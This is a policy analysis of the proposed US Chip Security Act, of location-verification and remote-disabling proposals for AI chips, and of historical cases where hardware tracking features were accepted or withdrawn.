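- periodic inspections or stock counts at the place where the chips should be;
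- periodic written confirmation that all chips are accounted for, from a US company that controls them or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The Commerce Department could accept inspections or company records instead of a timing check, though people often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. The bill would neither direct nor forbid the department to demand a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware.

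The rules would cover chips for AI data centres, but not ordinary main processors or any chips inside the United States. The department could waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and it had met other conditions.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible checks | 210 days | July 2027 |
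| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, and checks on exported chips | One year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger checks | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger checks | Two years after the study | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text extended the time for basic checks from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year. The June text was weaker still. The committee had wanted checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but Huizenga's amendment tied them to the department's own recommendations. The June text also let the department decide whether to ask companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, which the committee's version had required them to do.

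### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Huizenga included a clause stating that the proposal does not direct the department to require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area. The clause also covers anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

The bill differs from an earlier idea of Foster's. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he also wanted to stop chips from starting if they were not properly licensed.

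The clause guides how courts and officials read the law, but it does not forbid kill switches. A neighbouring clause leaves the department's other powers over exports unchanged, so officials might try to use those powers instead. The later study must also consider ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, which goes beyond locating them. A Chinese buyer could therefore accept that the bill requires no kill switch and still worry about later requirements.

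### Would it work on real chips?

The sponsors argued that the country needed to know where its chips went. "We're continuously seeing examples of Chinese espionage, theft, and diversion," Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said the technical tools already existed.

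The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before any law required it.

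The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that lobbies for the bill, replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. It added that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also complained that companies could not prove the technology worked globally while they opposed deploying it globally.

The prototypes are good evidence that timing is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips in other companies' data centres, behind firewalls and in countries with few trusted servers. The association's objection is therefore a reasonable argument for trials and a gradual start, but a poor one against the whole bill, since inspections and written confirmations are not new.

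The cost to industry is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, and that supplying information would cost companies less than $214 million a year. The estimate for companies excludes the cost of the checks themselves, because exporters have no right to a licence and the office therefore does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

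Supporters also said the bill would help sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that BIS could safely approve more exports if it could detect diversion. The June text calls only for the department to say whether it should relax export rules for chips with these checks, so any increase in exports would depend on a later decision that the bill doesn't guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to refuse more licences under the bill.

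### Location, users and trust

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or be used by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that nobody can track chips in real time on a large scale.

The second point is weaker because the bill does not require real-time tracking. The first is correct, because a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia without moving any chips. In November 2026 BIS dealt with remote access separately, by requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Location checks would help with smuggled hardware but not with rented computing, which needs rules like these.

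CSIS asked whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. The Action Fund answered that timing-based location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is largely true of the signal, since it reveals little more than a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. But the bill as a whole raises more concern about surveillance, because the department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. A foreign government that distrusts Washington might object more to that record than to the timing checks.

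Some people thought the bill was too weak. Rehman, who claimed no legal expertise, pointed out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company with advance notice could move incriminating items off-site. Rehman also wanted the register to be compulsory and thought a year was too long to wait for basic checks. However, the department could act before the deadlines and could choose to make inspections random.

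### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, a few days after the Chinese summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed to both governments. Nvidia denied that its chips had any of these functions and argued that no law should require them. Its chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so a hacker who gained control of a kill switch could do enormous damage.

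This is a strong argument against remote disabling, but it has little bearing on timing checks. In a timing check, a chip signs a number, and nobody gains a way to disable the chip. Nvidia did not discuss timing checks in the post.

The company also cited the Clipper chip and wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. But the best-known flaw let Clipper's own users escape wiretaps and did not help eavesdroppers.

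Nvidia rejected a comparison with phones, which owners can lock or erase remotely. It argued that optional, user-controlled software was very different from a permanent hardware switch. California's phone law supports this distinction, since it lets owners refuse the anti-theft lock. But Nvidia's argument also set a standard for its own software, which was optional when the company announced it four months later.

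### The optional monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs, the graphics processors used for AI. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server, and it sends readings to an online dashboard. The readings cover power use, temperature, workload, memory, the connections between chips, software settings and errors. Operators could use them to find a cooling problem or a GPU that was about to fail.

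Nvidia stressed that the service was opt-in and could only read data. It cannot change a GPU's settings or operation, so it cannot shut one down. The company also planned to publish the agent's source code for customers to inspect, which Intel has never allowed for its Management Engine.

The readings can also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. By May 2026 the company was also advertising a cryptographic check of each GPU's integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from communication delays, the principle behind the bill's timing checks.

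### What Nvidia told Foster

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could carry out the bill's location requirements. He recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," and said "they never put anything in writing," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

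Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and nobody has confirmed his account of the conversations. But it is plausible, because Nvidia was already promoting a tool to customers that could indicate which country a chip was in. If he is right, Nvidia's trade association was publicly doubting something that Nvidia's own staff considered possible. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a company may be able to build a feature and still think a legal deadline for it unwise.

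### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some

Pressure on Nvidia increased later that month, when news reports described a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive whose former employer was under investigation by US authorities for smuggling GPUs into China. Huang was due to answer questions in Congress in the first week of December, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

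On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These newer cloud companies, which mainly rent out AI computing, will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a new head of compliance would answer to both Huang and the board.

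The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to show Congress it was acting, although the company presented the change as part of a wider compliance programme. Within a year of introducing the software as opt-in, Nvidia had made it compulsory for one group of customers. Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches, but these customers no longer have the free choice that the company contrasted with hardware controls in August 2025.

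At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than a quarter of the number thought to have been smuggled into China in the previous two years. Smugglers have no reason to install the agent, but requiring it could still reveal missing chips. If a company buys 1,000 GPUs and only 900 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 100.

It is less certain that the tool would catch a dishonest customer. The agent runs on the customer's own servers, and software could fake the Pentium III's serial number because it too ran on a machine the user controlled. Signed replies from the GPU would make faking a location much harder. Nvidia did not explain in its announcement how it would protect the location result, and CSET had found inventory software in general too insecure.

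Early reaction from the trade was cautious. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US measures were "another hurdle" for honest customers. He feared the licence rules for South-East Asia would end up "vilifying an entire region". He was much more willing to accept Fleet Intelligence, saying his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

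Cloud companies may accept the software even if they dislike it, because they need Nvidia's chips and may find it easier to buy more if they can prove where their GPUs are. But this is one reseller's reasoning, which is weak evidence, and cloud companies have had only a few days to respond.

### The bill on 6 December 2026

Three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, are due to go into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Faisal reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that Bloomberg expected its text within days.

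The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 6 December. Congress had not passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The wording could still change, including the one-year deadline and the clause on kill switches.

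## Identities, usage limits and remote disabling proposed for AI chips

A location check can show roughly where a chip is, but not who owns it or what it is computing. Researchers have therefore proposed a register of AI chips and their owners, a licence that a chip needs to keep running at full speed, and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. No government or chip maker is yet known to use any of these controls on AI chips. Their designers admit that governments could abuse them. Sharing the keys among several governments is the most important safeguard, but it is less developed than the controls.

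### What data-centre GPUs already contain

Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the H100 also checks the signature on its firmware before running it and can produce signed reports about its condition. Cloud companies use these functions for security when several customers share hardware.

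The H100 also has counters that record calculations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance. The counters don't send their readings to a government. The proposals would either require owners to share some of this information or make the chip act on it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that leading chips already had much of what these controls need. But CNAS warned that chipmakers do not typically design such functions to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Chip security normally protects the user from outsiders, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that here the user may be the attacker.

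### A register of chips and owners

Under a chip register, the factory would record each chip's identity, sellers and buyers would report every transfer, and the last owner would report scrapping the chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal to make all these reports compulsory. An inspector could request a signed reply from a chip and look the chip up in the register, so an owner could not pass off a similar chip as one that had gone missing.

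Ansari compares a register of AI chips to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. A register is easier to keep for AI chips than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023. Ansari rates the register as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no basic research. It would not automatically cover chips already sold, which will remain useful for years.

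An owner registering its AI chips would reveal how many it has, when it bought them and who bought any it sold. A company might not want competitors to learn this. Registration alone would not affect how a chip runs, but usage limits and remote disabling would probably need a register to work well.

### A licence that runs out

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips. O'Gara, Kulp and others describe how it could work.

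1. The maker stores a device number and the licence issuer's public key in the chip, where nobody can change them.
2. The owner applies for a licence. The issuer signs a file that names the chip and states how much work it may do.
3. The chip checks the signature and the device number, and rejects a licence it has used before.
4. A meter subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

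The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 11.7 quadrillion in 90 days. A licence for that many cycles would last 90 days if the chip ran continuously, or 180 days if the owner switched it off half the time.

In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. A training job that normally takes 30 days would then take more than eight years.

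The issuer can disable a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block a command to stop. Disconnecting a stolen tractor's antenna may prevent a remote lock, but disconnecting a licensed chip would not extend its licence.

CNAS proposed such licences mainly to enforce export controls. The issuer could decline to renew a licence if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required check. Supporters cite Intel On Demand, through which Intel already sells licences for extra functions in server processors. This is good evidence that the technology can work commercially, but weaker evidence that buyers would accept operating licences, because these would restrict functions they had already paid for.

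Owners could no longer be sure that a chip they had bought would keep working. They would also reveal information about their business, since an issuer that sees how quickly each chip uses up its allowance can estimate how heavily the chip is used. Shorter licences would give the issuer more control and more information.

Some designs would build the licence check more deeply into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small circuits that each check for permission separately. Ansari gives figures of up to 40,000 transistors per circuit and 10,000 circuits per chip, which comes to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Space on the chip is therefore a minor obstacle compared with the years it takes to design new chips and replace old ones.

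rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests combining licences with another limit, selling chips in fixed sets. Chips in a set would exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside it, so an owner could not later combine several sets into a large system for training AI. Ansari considers this kind of limit speculative when built into the chips themselves.

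CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could make the necessary hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development. The CNAS estimate assumed that chip companies would do the work, so Ansari's rating does not refute it.

### A second processor that checks the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG, which puts a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip or group of chips. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their work on it. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside it, so it can read all the data and instructions that pass through. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the chip.

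Suppose several countries agree that nobody may use more than 10 units of computation to train a model. Three groups of chips contribute 3, 4 and 2 units. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. The last one adds up the receipts, gets 9, and signs a statement that the total is below 10. An outside inspector sees only that statement, not the exact total, the training data or the model's design.

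The processor could also enforce the limit. If the next step needed 2 more units, the processor would block the chip from running it. The owner would then lose some control over what the chip computes, and whoever signs rule updates could change the limits after the sale.

Some rules are impossible to check this way. A processor can detect that a model is searching for weaknesses in a computer system, but it cannot determine whether the owner wants to repair them or exploit them, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists further requirements, including a reliable clock and enough speed to carry out the checks. Ansari notes that no published work has addressed how much the processor would slow the chip down.

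Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expected a very high standard of physical security to take several years. Ansari's April 2026 rating is closer to Petrie and colleagues' estimate.

| Proposal | What the owner reveals | What the owner could lose | Readiness in April 2026 |
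|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Number of chips, purchases and sales | Nothing directly | Near-term |
| Renewable licence | Which chips are in use, and perhaps how heavily | Most or all of the chip's performance | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processor that only verifies | Agreed facts about the work | Nothing, unless updates are compulsory | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processor that enforces rules | Possibly nothing beyond the chip's identity | The ability to run forbidden work | Needs research and development |

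### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants Congress to go further than location checks. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

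No bill text or further detail was public by 6 December, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how often they would expire and whether chips inside the United States would need them. "Connect" could mean joining the internet or joining other chips in a data centre. A single check when a chip connects would give the government much less power than a licence the owner had to keep renewing.

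The plan resembles Foster's May 2025 idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting, which Reuters described as technically more complex than checking location.

It could also make the current bill harder to defend abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location software is not a kill switch. But an operating licence could slow down or disable a chip. Chinese officials who suspect that location checks are a first step towards control could now cite a sponsor's own plans as evidence.

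### What the designers say about abuse

Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use poorly designed controls to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and note that companies may fear leaks of trade secrets.

CNAS argued that these controls need no secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. A published licence requirement is not secret, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but buyers may still object that somebody else can stop their chips. In a December 2024 paper, CNAS acknowledged that such mechanisms could be desirable or undesirable, contrasting Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects iPhone users, with a design from the NSA.

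Petrie and colleagues also argue that states would adopt a comprehensive system only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In that case, governments would impose some oversight anyway, and the proposed design could make it more private. This is a reasonable defence of an international treaty, but the steps they outline begin long before one. Companies would first add the functions for security, and governments could then require them in exported chips. Until a treaty existed, one government might hold most of the power, without the international safeguards the design relies on.

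### Open designs and shared keys

To earn trust, the designers would publish the guarantee processor's design and source code. Publishing the code would not prove that the chips use it. British inspectors read Huawei's source code but could not match it to the software in the company's equipment. Countries could also take sample chips apart to check that they match the published design. This destroys the samples, so inspectors would have to assume that the remaining chips were the same.

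Petrie and colleagues also suggest sharing the power to sign licences among several governments. If all five governments in a group must approve each renewal, any one of them can stop a chip by refusing, which a government worried about dangerous AI might want. If one approval is enough, a chip stops only when all five refuse, which a buyer worried about Washington would want. The same buyer would want changes to the rules to require more signatures, because that makes it harder to add restrictions.

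The governments must also be independent of one another, unlike the two agencies that held Clipper's keys. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when a party does not respond.

Limiting the processor to verification would remove the function that most resembles a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues say this version would give states no new coercive power. But they also suggest that the processor could block a chip that has not installed an update within, for example, three months. Whoever signs the updates could then disable chips by withholding updates, so a verification-only design would also need to let chips keep running without them.

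Another safeguard is a "bill of rights" for chip owners, which would keep certain uses available without a licence. It might cover small groups of chips, and programs that the authorities have already approved as safe. However, the authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in those permissions later, because they could not force owners to install the correction.

### Critics and foreign buyers

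Rohlf (2024) compared the CNAS and RAND proposals to the digital locks that restrict copying of films and games. Rohlf argued that the controls would have to be nearly perfect, because foreign governments would put far more effort into breaking them than people put into unlocking iPhones. The controls would also have to be in every sufficiently powerful GPU, or buyers would use chips without them.

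Ansari answers that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering. CNAS also recommended tamper-evident hardware as an intermediate step. This approach would work well for data centres that accept inspections but poorly for smuggled chips, which inspectors may never see.

CSIS warned that buyers might see chip-level controls as intrusive or unreliable, which would help foreign suppliers present themselves as more neutral. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* also notes that trusted semiconductors still lack a clear definition. A government's ability to restrict a chip's use may lead the government to trust the chip and buyers to distrust it.

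*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. Ansari similarly expects many states to reject remote disabling because it would concentrate so much power over them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful about agreements between rival powers. Their simple model suggests that an agreement could last if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and valued victory at not much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If that balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01. The state would gain almost nothing, but a state that saw less danger might still break the agreement.

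For ordinary buyers, the main attraction would be access to better chips. CNAS wanted the US government to promise chip companies easier exports if they added the security features. O'Gara and colleagues also thought reliable controls could reduce the need for export restrictions, but they thought governments might demand extremely high confidence before lifting any. Foreign companies could therefore accept chips that the US government can disable and still need its permission to buy more.

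## What decided whether a feature was accepted or withdrawn

The features that manufacturers withdrew mostly benefited someone other than the buyer, and manufacturers usually withdrew them only when buyers could easily avoid the product. They kept features that buyers found useful or could not avoid. Proof that someone had misused a feature made little difference.

The table compares twelve features. "Who decides" means the person or organization that chooses when the feature acts, which may not be the company that runs its server.

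| Feature | Who mainly benefits | Who decides | Default | Can the owner undo it? | Buyers' alternatives | Proven abuse | Legal mandate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Police | Two US agencies | On | No | Other phones, free software | None known | No | Withdrawn |
| Pentium III number | Online shops, software companies | Any program could read it | On in the chip | Only until a restart | AMD processors | None known | No | Withdrawn |
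| Server number (PPIN) | Server owners | The owner's administrators | Off in the chip, but Linux can turn it on | Yes, by hiding it | AMD has the same | None known | No | Accepted |
| Printer dots | Police | Printer makers | On | No | No colour laser printer known to be safe | None known | None known | Kept |
| iPhone advertising number | Advertisers | Apple, later the owner | On until 2021, then off | Yes | Android phones | None known | No | Made opt-in |
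| Palladium | Software and film companies | Software companies | Never released | By turning off the chip | Existing Windows | None | A bill failed | Mostly dropped |
| TPM in Windows 11 | Microsoft and PC owners | Microsoft sets the requirement | On | Yes, but Windows 11 requires it | Linux, or Windows 10 for a time | None known | No | Kept |
| Management processors | Company administrators | Intel and AMD | On | Only partly | None among current PC chips | Yes, by hackers | No | Kept |
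| Phone activation lock | Phone owners | The owner | Prompt during set-up | Yes | Phones without a lock, before 2015 | None known | California and, more loosely, Minnesota | Accepted, then adopted by law |
| Deere's limits on repair software | Deere and its dealers | Deere | On | Only through a dealer until 2025 | Few | Alleged, never tried | No | Loosened |
| HP's cartridge check | HP | HP | On | On some models | Other makers' printers | A fine for poor disclosure | No | Kept |
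| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | The US government and chip operators | Nvidia | Opt-in, then compulsory for non-US neoclouds | Not for those neoclouds | Few for neoclouds | None known | Not yet | Undecided |

### Simple rules and the cases that defy them

Nvidia's software is too new to judge, which leaves eleven cases. The maker or government made concessions in five of them: Clipper, the Pentium III number, the iPhone advertising number, Palladium and Deere's repair software. The other six features stayed.

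| Rule | Cases that fit, out of 11 | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A feature stays if it mainly helps the buyer and gives ground if it does not | 8 | Printer dots, HP's check, and management processors, which help companies but not home users |
| A feature gives ground if buyers can easily avoid it and stays if they cannot | 8 | Activation lock, HP's check, Deere |
| A feature gives ground if somebody has proved abuse and stays if nobody has | 4 | Clipper, Pentium III, iPhone number, Palladium, Deere, HP's check, management processors |
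| A feature gives ground only if it mainly helps somebody else *and* buyers can easily avoid it | 9 | HP's check, Deere |

Manufacturers kept printer tracking dots after the public learned about them, and Intel kept its Management Engine despite serious flaws and misuse by hackers. In both cases, campaigners had no safe alternative to recommend.

HP and Deere do not fit the combined rule. Customers can avoid HP's check by buying another brand of printer, but those who discover it when a cartridge stops working have already paid for the HP printer. Deere's customers had few alternatives, yet the company made concessions after farmers and the FTC sued, so legal pressure can evidently move a company that faces little competition.

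Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, switching from an iPhone to an Android phone did little to help owners escape an advertising number, because Android phones had one too. If iPhone owners are counted as having no easy alternative, the combined rule fits eight cases.

### Four pairs of similar features

The identifying numbers in the Pentium III and Xeon do almost the same job, but home users bought many of the Pentiums and data-centre operators bought the Xeons. The designs also differ, because any program could read the Pentium's number and only privileged software can read a Xeon's, so the comparison can't show whether the buyers or the access rules mattered more. Whether the number was on by default probably mattered less, because some servers run with it switched on and nobody organised a protest. A home PC with a Xeon-style number switched on would separate the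 effects of buyers and access, but PC makers lock that number in the machines they sell to the public.

A phone's activation lock and a manufacturer's lock on a tractor can both stop a working machine until a company's server unlocks it. Apple runs the server for its phones, so it has at least as much technical control as Deere, but the phone's owner decides when to lock and unlock it. The case of the combines stolen in Melitopol comes closest to an experiment, because the maker and the machines were the same as in the repair dispute, but the lock stopped a thief instead of a farmer. Even Deere's critics enjoyed that. This pair gives the clearest result of the four, although the evidence is what people said rather than what they bought.

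Governments backed both the Clipper chip and the phone lock laws, but the phone locks did better. This may be because a phone lock protects the phone's owner. Clipper also protected its buyer from eavesdroppers, but the part that distinguished it from other encryption served only the police. Price is a serious rival explanation, because Clipper phone boxes were expensive and the phone locks were free. Compulsion can't explain the difference, since Clipper was voluntary and California's phone lock law was mandatory. Fear of the authorities can't either, because civil liberties groups warned about government misuse of both.

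In 2002 critics of the TPM feared remote control, while in 2021 most complaints were about having to replace a working PC. Familiarity with the chip may have reduced the opposition, but mostly different people protested each time, so the earlier critics may not have changed their minds.

### Market power, attention and timing

Intel dropped its processor serial number even though it dominated the market in 1999, yet it kept the Management Engine. The products AMD was selling at the time explain this difference better than market power, which explains little by itself.

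The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints about hardware seem to work best when customers can leave, even if few do. The Pentium III boycott had no known effect on sales, but its organisers could name a rival product.

The printer dots and the Management Engine stayed after wide publicity, so lack of attention doesn't explain why they survived, though it can delay a protest. Activation lock also got plenty of attention, most of it favourable.

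Timing seems a better explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Microsoft dropped most of Palladium before releasing it, and Intel changed the serial number's default a month before the Pentium III went on sale. However, Apple restricted its advertising number almost nine years after introducing it, and Deere loosened its rules long after farmers had bought the tractors. A feature may be more likely to survive if other things depend on it, as with the Management Engine. Printer dots are again an exception, because they persisted even though printers would work just as well without them.

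### How much a dozen cases can prove

Nine correct answers out of eleven sounds impressive. Somebody who tossed a coin for each case would get nine or more right only 67 times in 2,048, or about 3% of the time. But the combined rule joins two of the seven factors in the first table, and seven factors make 21 possible pairs. If 21 unrelated rules each guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them would get nine or more right is about even:

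1 − (1 − 67/2,048)²¹ ≈ 0.50

Real rules overlap, so this figure is rough, but it shows how easily someone who already knows the outcomes can find a rule that fits them.

Most of these features are well known because people fought over them, so the table probably leaves out many that buyers accepted without complaint. The eleven cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than eleven independent cases would. For example, the dispute over the Pentium III shaped the design of the server number.

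These cases can refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Exposure does not always lead to a feature's withdrawal, and neither does proven abuse. The cases do not establish how likely buyers are to accept the next feature.

### What people say about privacy and what they do

Experiments help explain why defaults matter so much and why an unpopular feature often loses its maker few sales. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of MIT students choosing a digital wallet. Students saw the featured wallets in random order, and the order affected which one they adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy, and more information about the trade-offs did not make students act more consistently.

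In a gift-card experiment described in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people who started with an anonymous $10 card tended to keep it rather than swap it for a trackable $12 one. People who started with the trackable card also tended to keep it rather than give up $2 for anonymity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to loss aversion, because losses feel larger than gains and the default determines whether people see privacy as something to lose or something to buy. It therefore predicts far less sharing under opt-in than under an otherwise identical opt-out system. This matches what happened on the iPhone, where about half of users or more did not opt in to tracking once apps had to ask.

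In an experiment described in the same account of the gift cards, people who could choose which of their survey answers the researchers would publish disclosed more sensitive information than people without that choice. This may partly explain why owners accept phone locks they control. It also means that an off switch can make people comfortable with a feature without making it safer.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that such behaviour reveals what people want. *An Empathy-Based Sandbox Approach to Bridge the Privacy Gap* (2023) summarises his argument that the behaviour in these studies is specific to one context, while the concerns people express are much more general. A student's willingness to give away a friend's details for a small reward does not show what the student thinks about government-held keys.

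Some people act on their privacy concerns. *The Perfect Storm* (2018) reports that 87% of US respondents had heard of the Snowden disclosures, and that 34% of those, or about 30% of all respondents, said they had changed their behaviour. In an earlier study that the review covers, almost 90% of students said privacy concerned them, but their use of protective tools was consistently low.

These findings apply to individuals making small decisions. A cloud company that spends billions on chips has lawyers and security staff to read the terms, so the order of a list or a $2 bonus is unlikely to sway it.

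### Who has asked about AI chips

The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,023 likely US voters on 18 June 2026 and found that 60% supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). Support was highest among Republicans, at 68%, compared with 57% among Democrats and 54% among independents.

The institute's announcement describes the bill as adding "security checks" and reports of diversion, but does not mention tracking a chip's location. Apple's experience suggests that this omission matters, because fewer people agreed when a prompt asked about "tracking". The responses are also a poor guide to whether buyers would object, because American voters would get whatever security the bill provides, while foreign companies and governments would have to accept the checks. No known survey has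 asked data-centre operators or foreign buyers what they would tolerate.

### States as beneficiaries and suspects

Location checks mainly help the US government, and for an honest foreign cloud company they are mostly a burden. In this respect they resemble the Clipper chip more than a phone lock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law cites Clipper in its case against the Chip Security Act.

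People who disliked Clipper could use cheap encryption software instead, but a company that wants Nvidia's fastest chips has no cheap substitute. Clipper's failure is therefore a poor guide to whether companies would stop buying the chips, though it may be useful for judging how much they would resent the feature.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make the US appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology. California's phone law is a partial counterexample, since people kept buying phones despite the mandate. But that law let owners refuse the lock, and its buyers lived in the same state as the lawmakers, whereas foreign buyers of American chips have no vote in Congress.

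Foreign governments have more to lose than their companies. Ansari notes that countries with hardly any AI computing of their own, which some researchers call the "Compute Desert", have little prospect of using chip controls to influence AI themselves. They would be subject to the controls without a share in running them.

### A few large buyers

Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026 (16%, 15% and 13%), according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). A direct customer can be a server maker that resells the chips, so the final owners may be less concentrated. Buyers this large can still object privately and negotiate an exemption rather than petition publicly, as some of Intel's government customers did with the Management Engine, so their public silence would be weak evidence that they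 were content.

Some buyers have much better alternatives than others. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, supplied $60.1 billion of that and are developing their own chips (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). Neoclouds and AI laboratories supplied the other $47.5 billion, and Tunguz describes them as having no competing chips.

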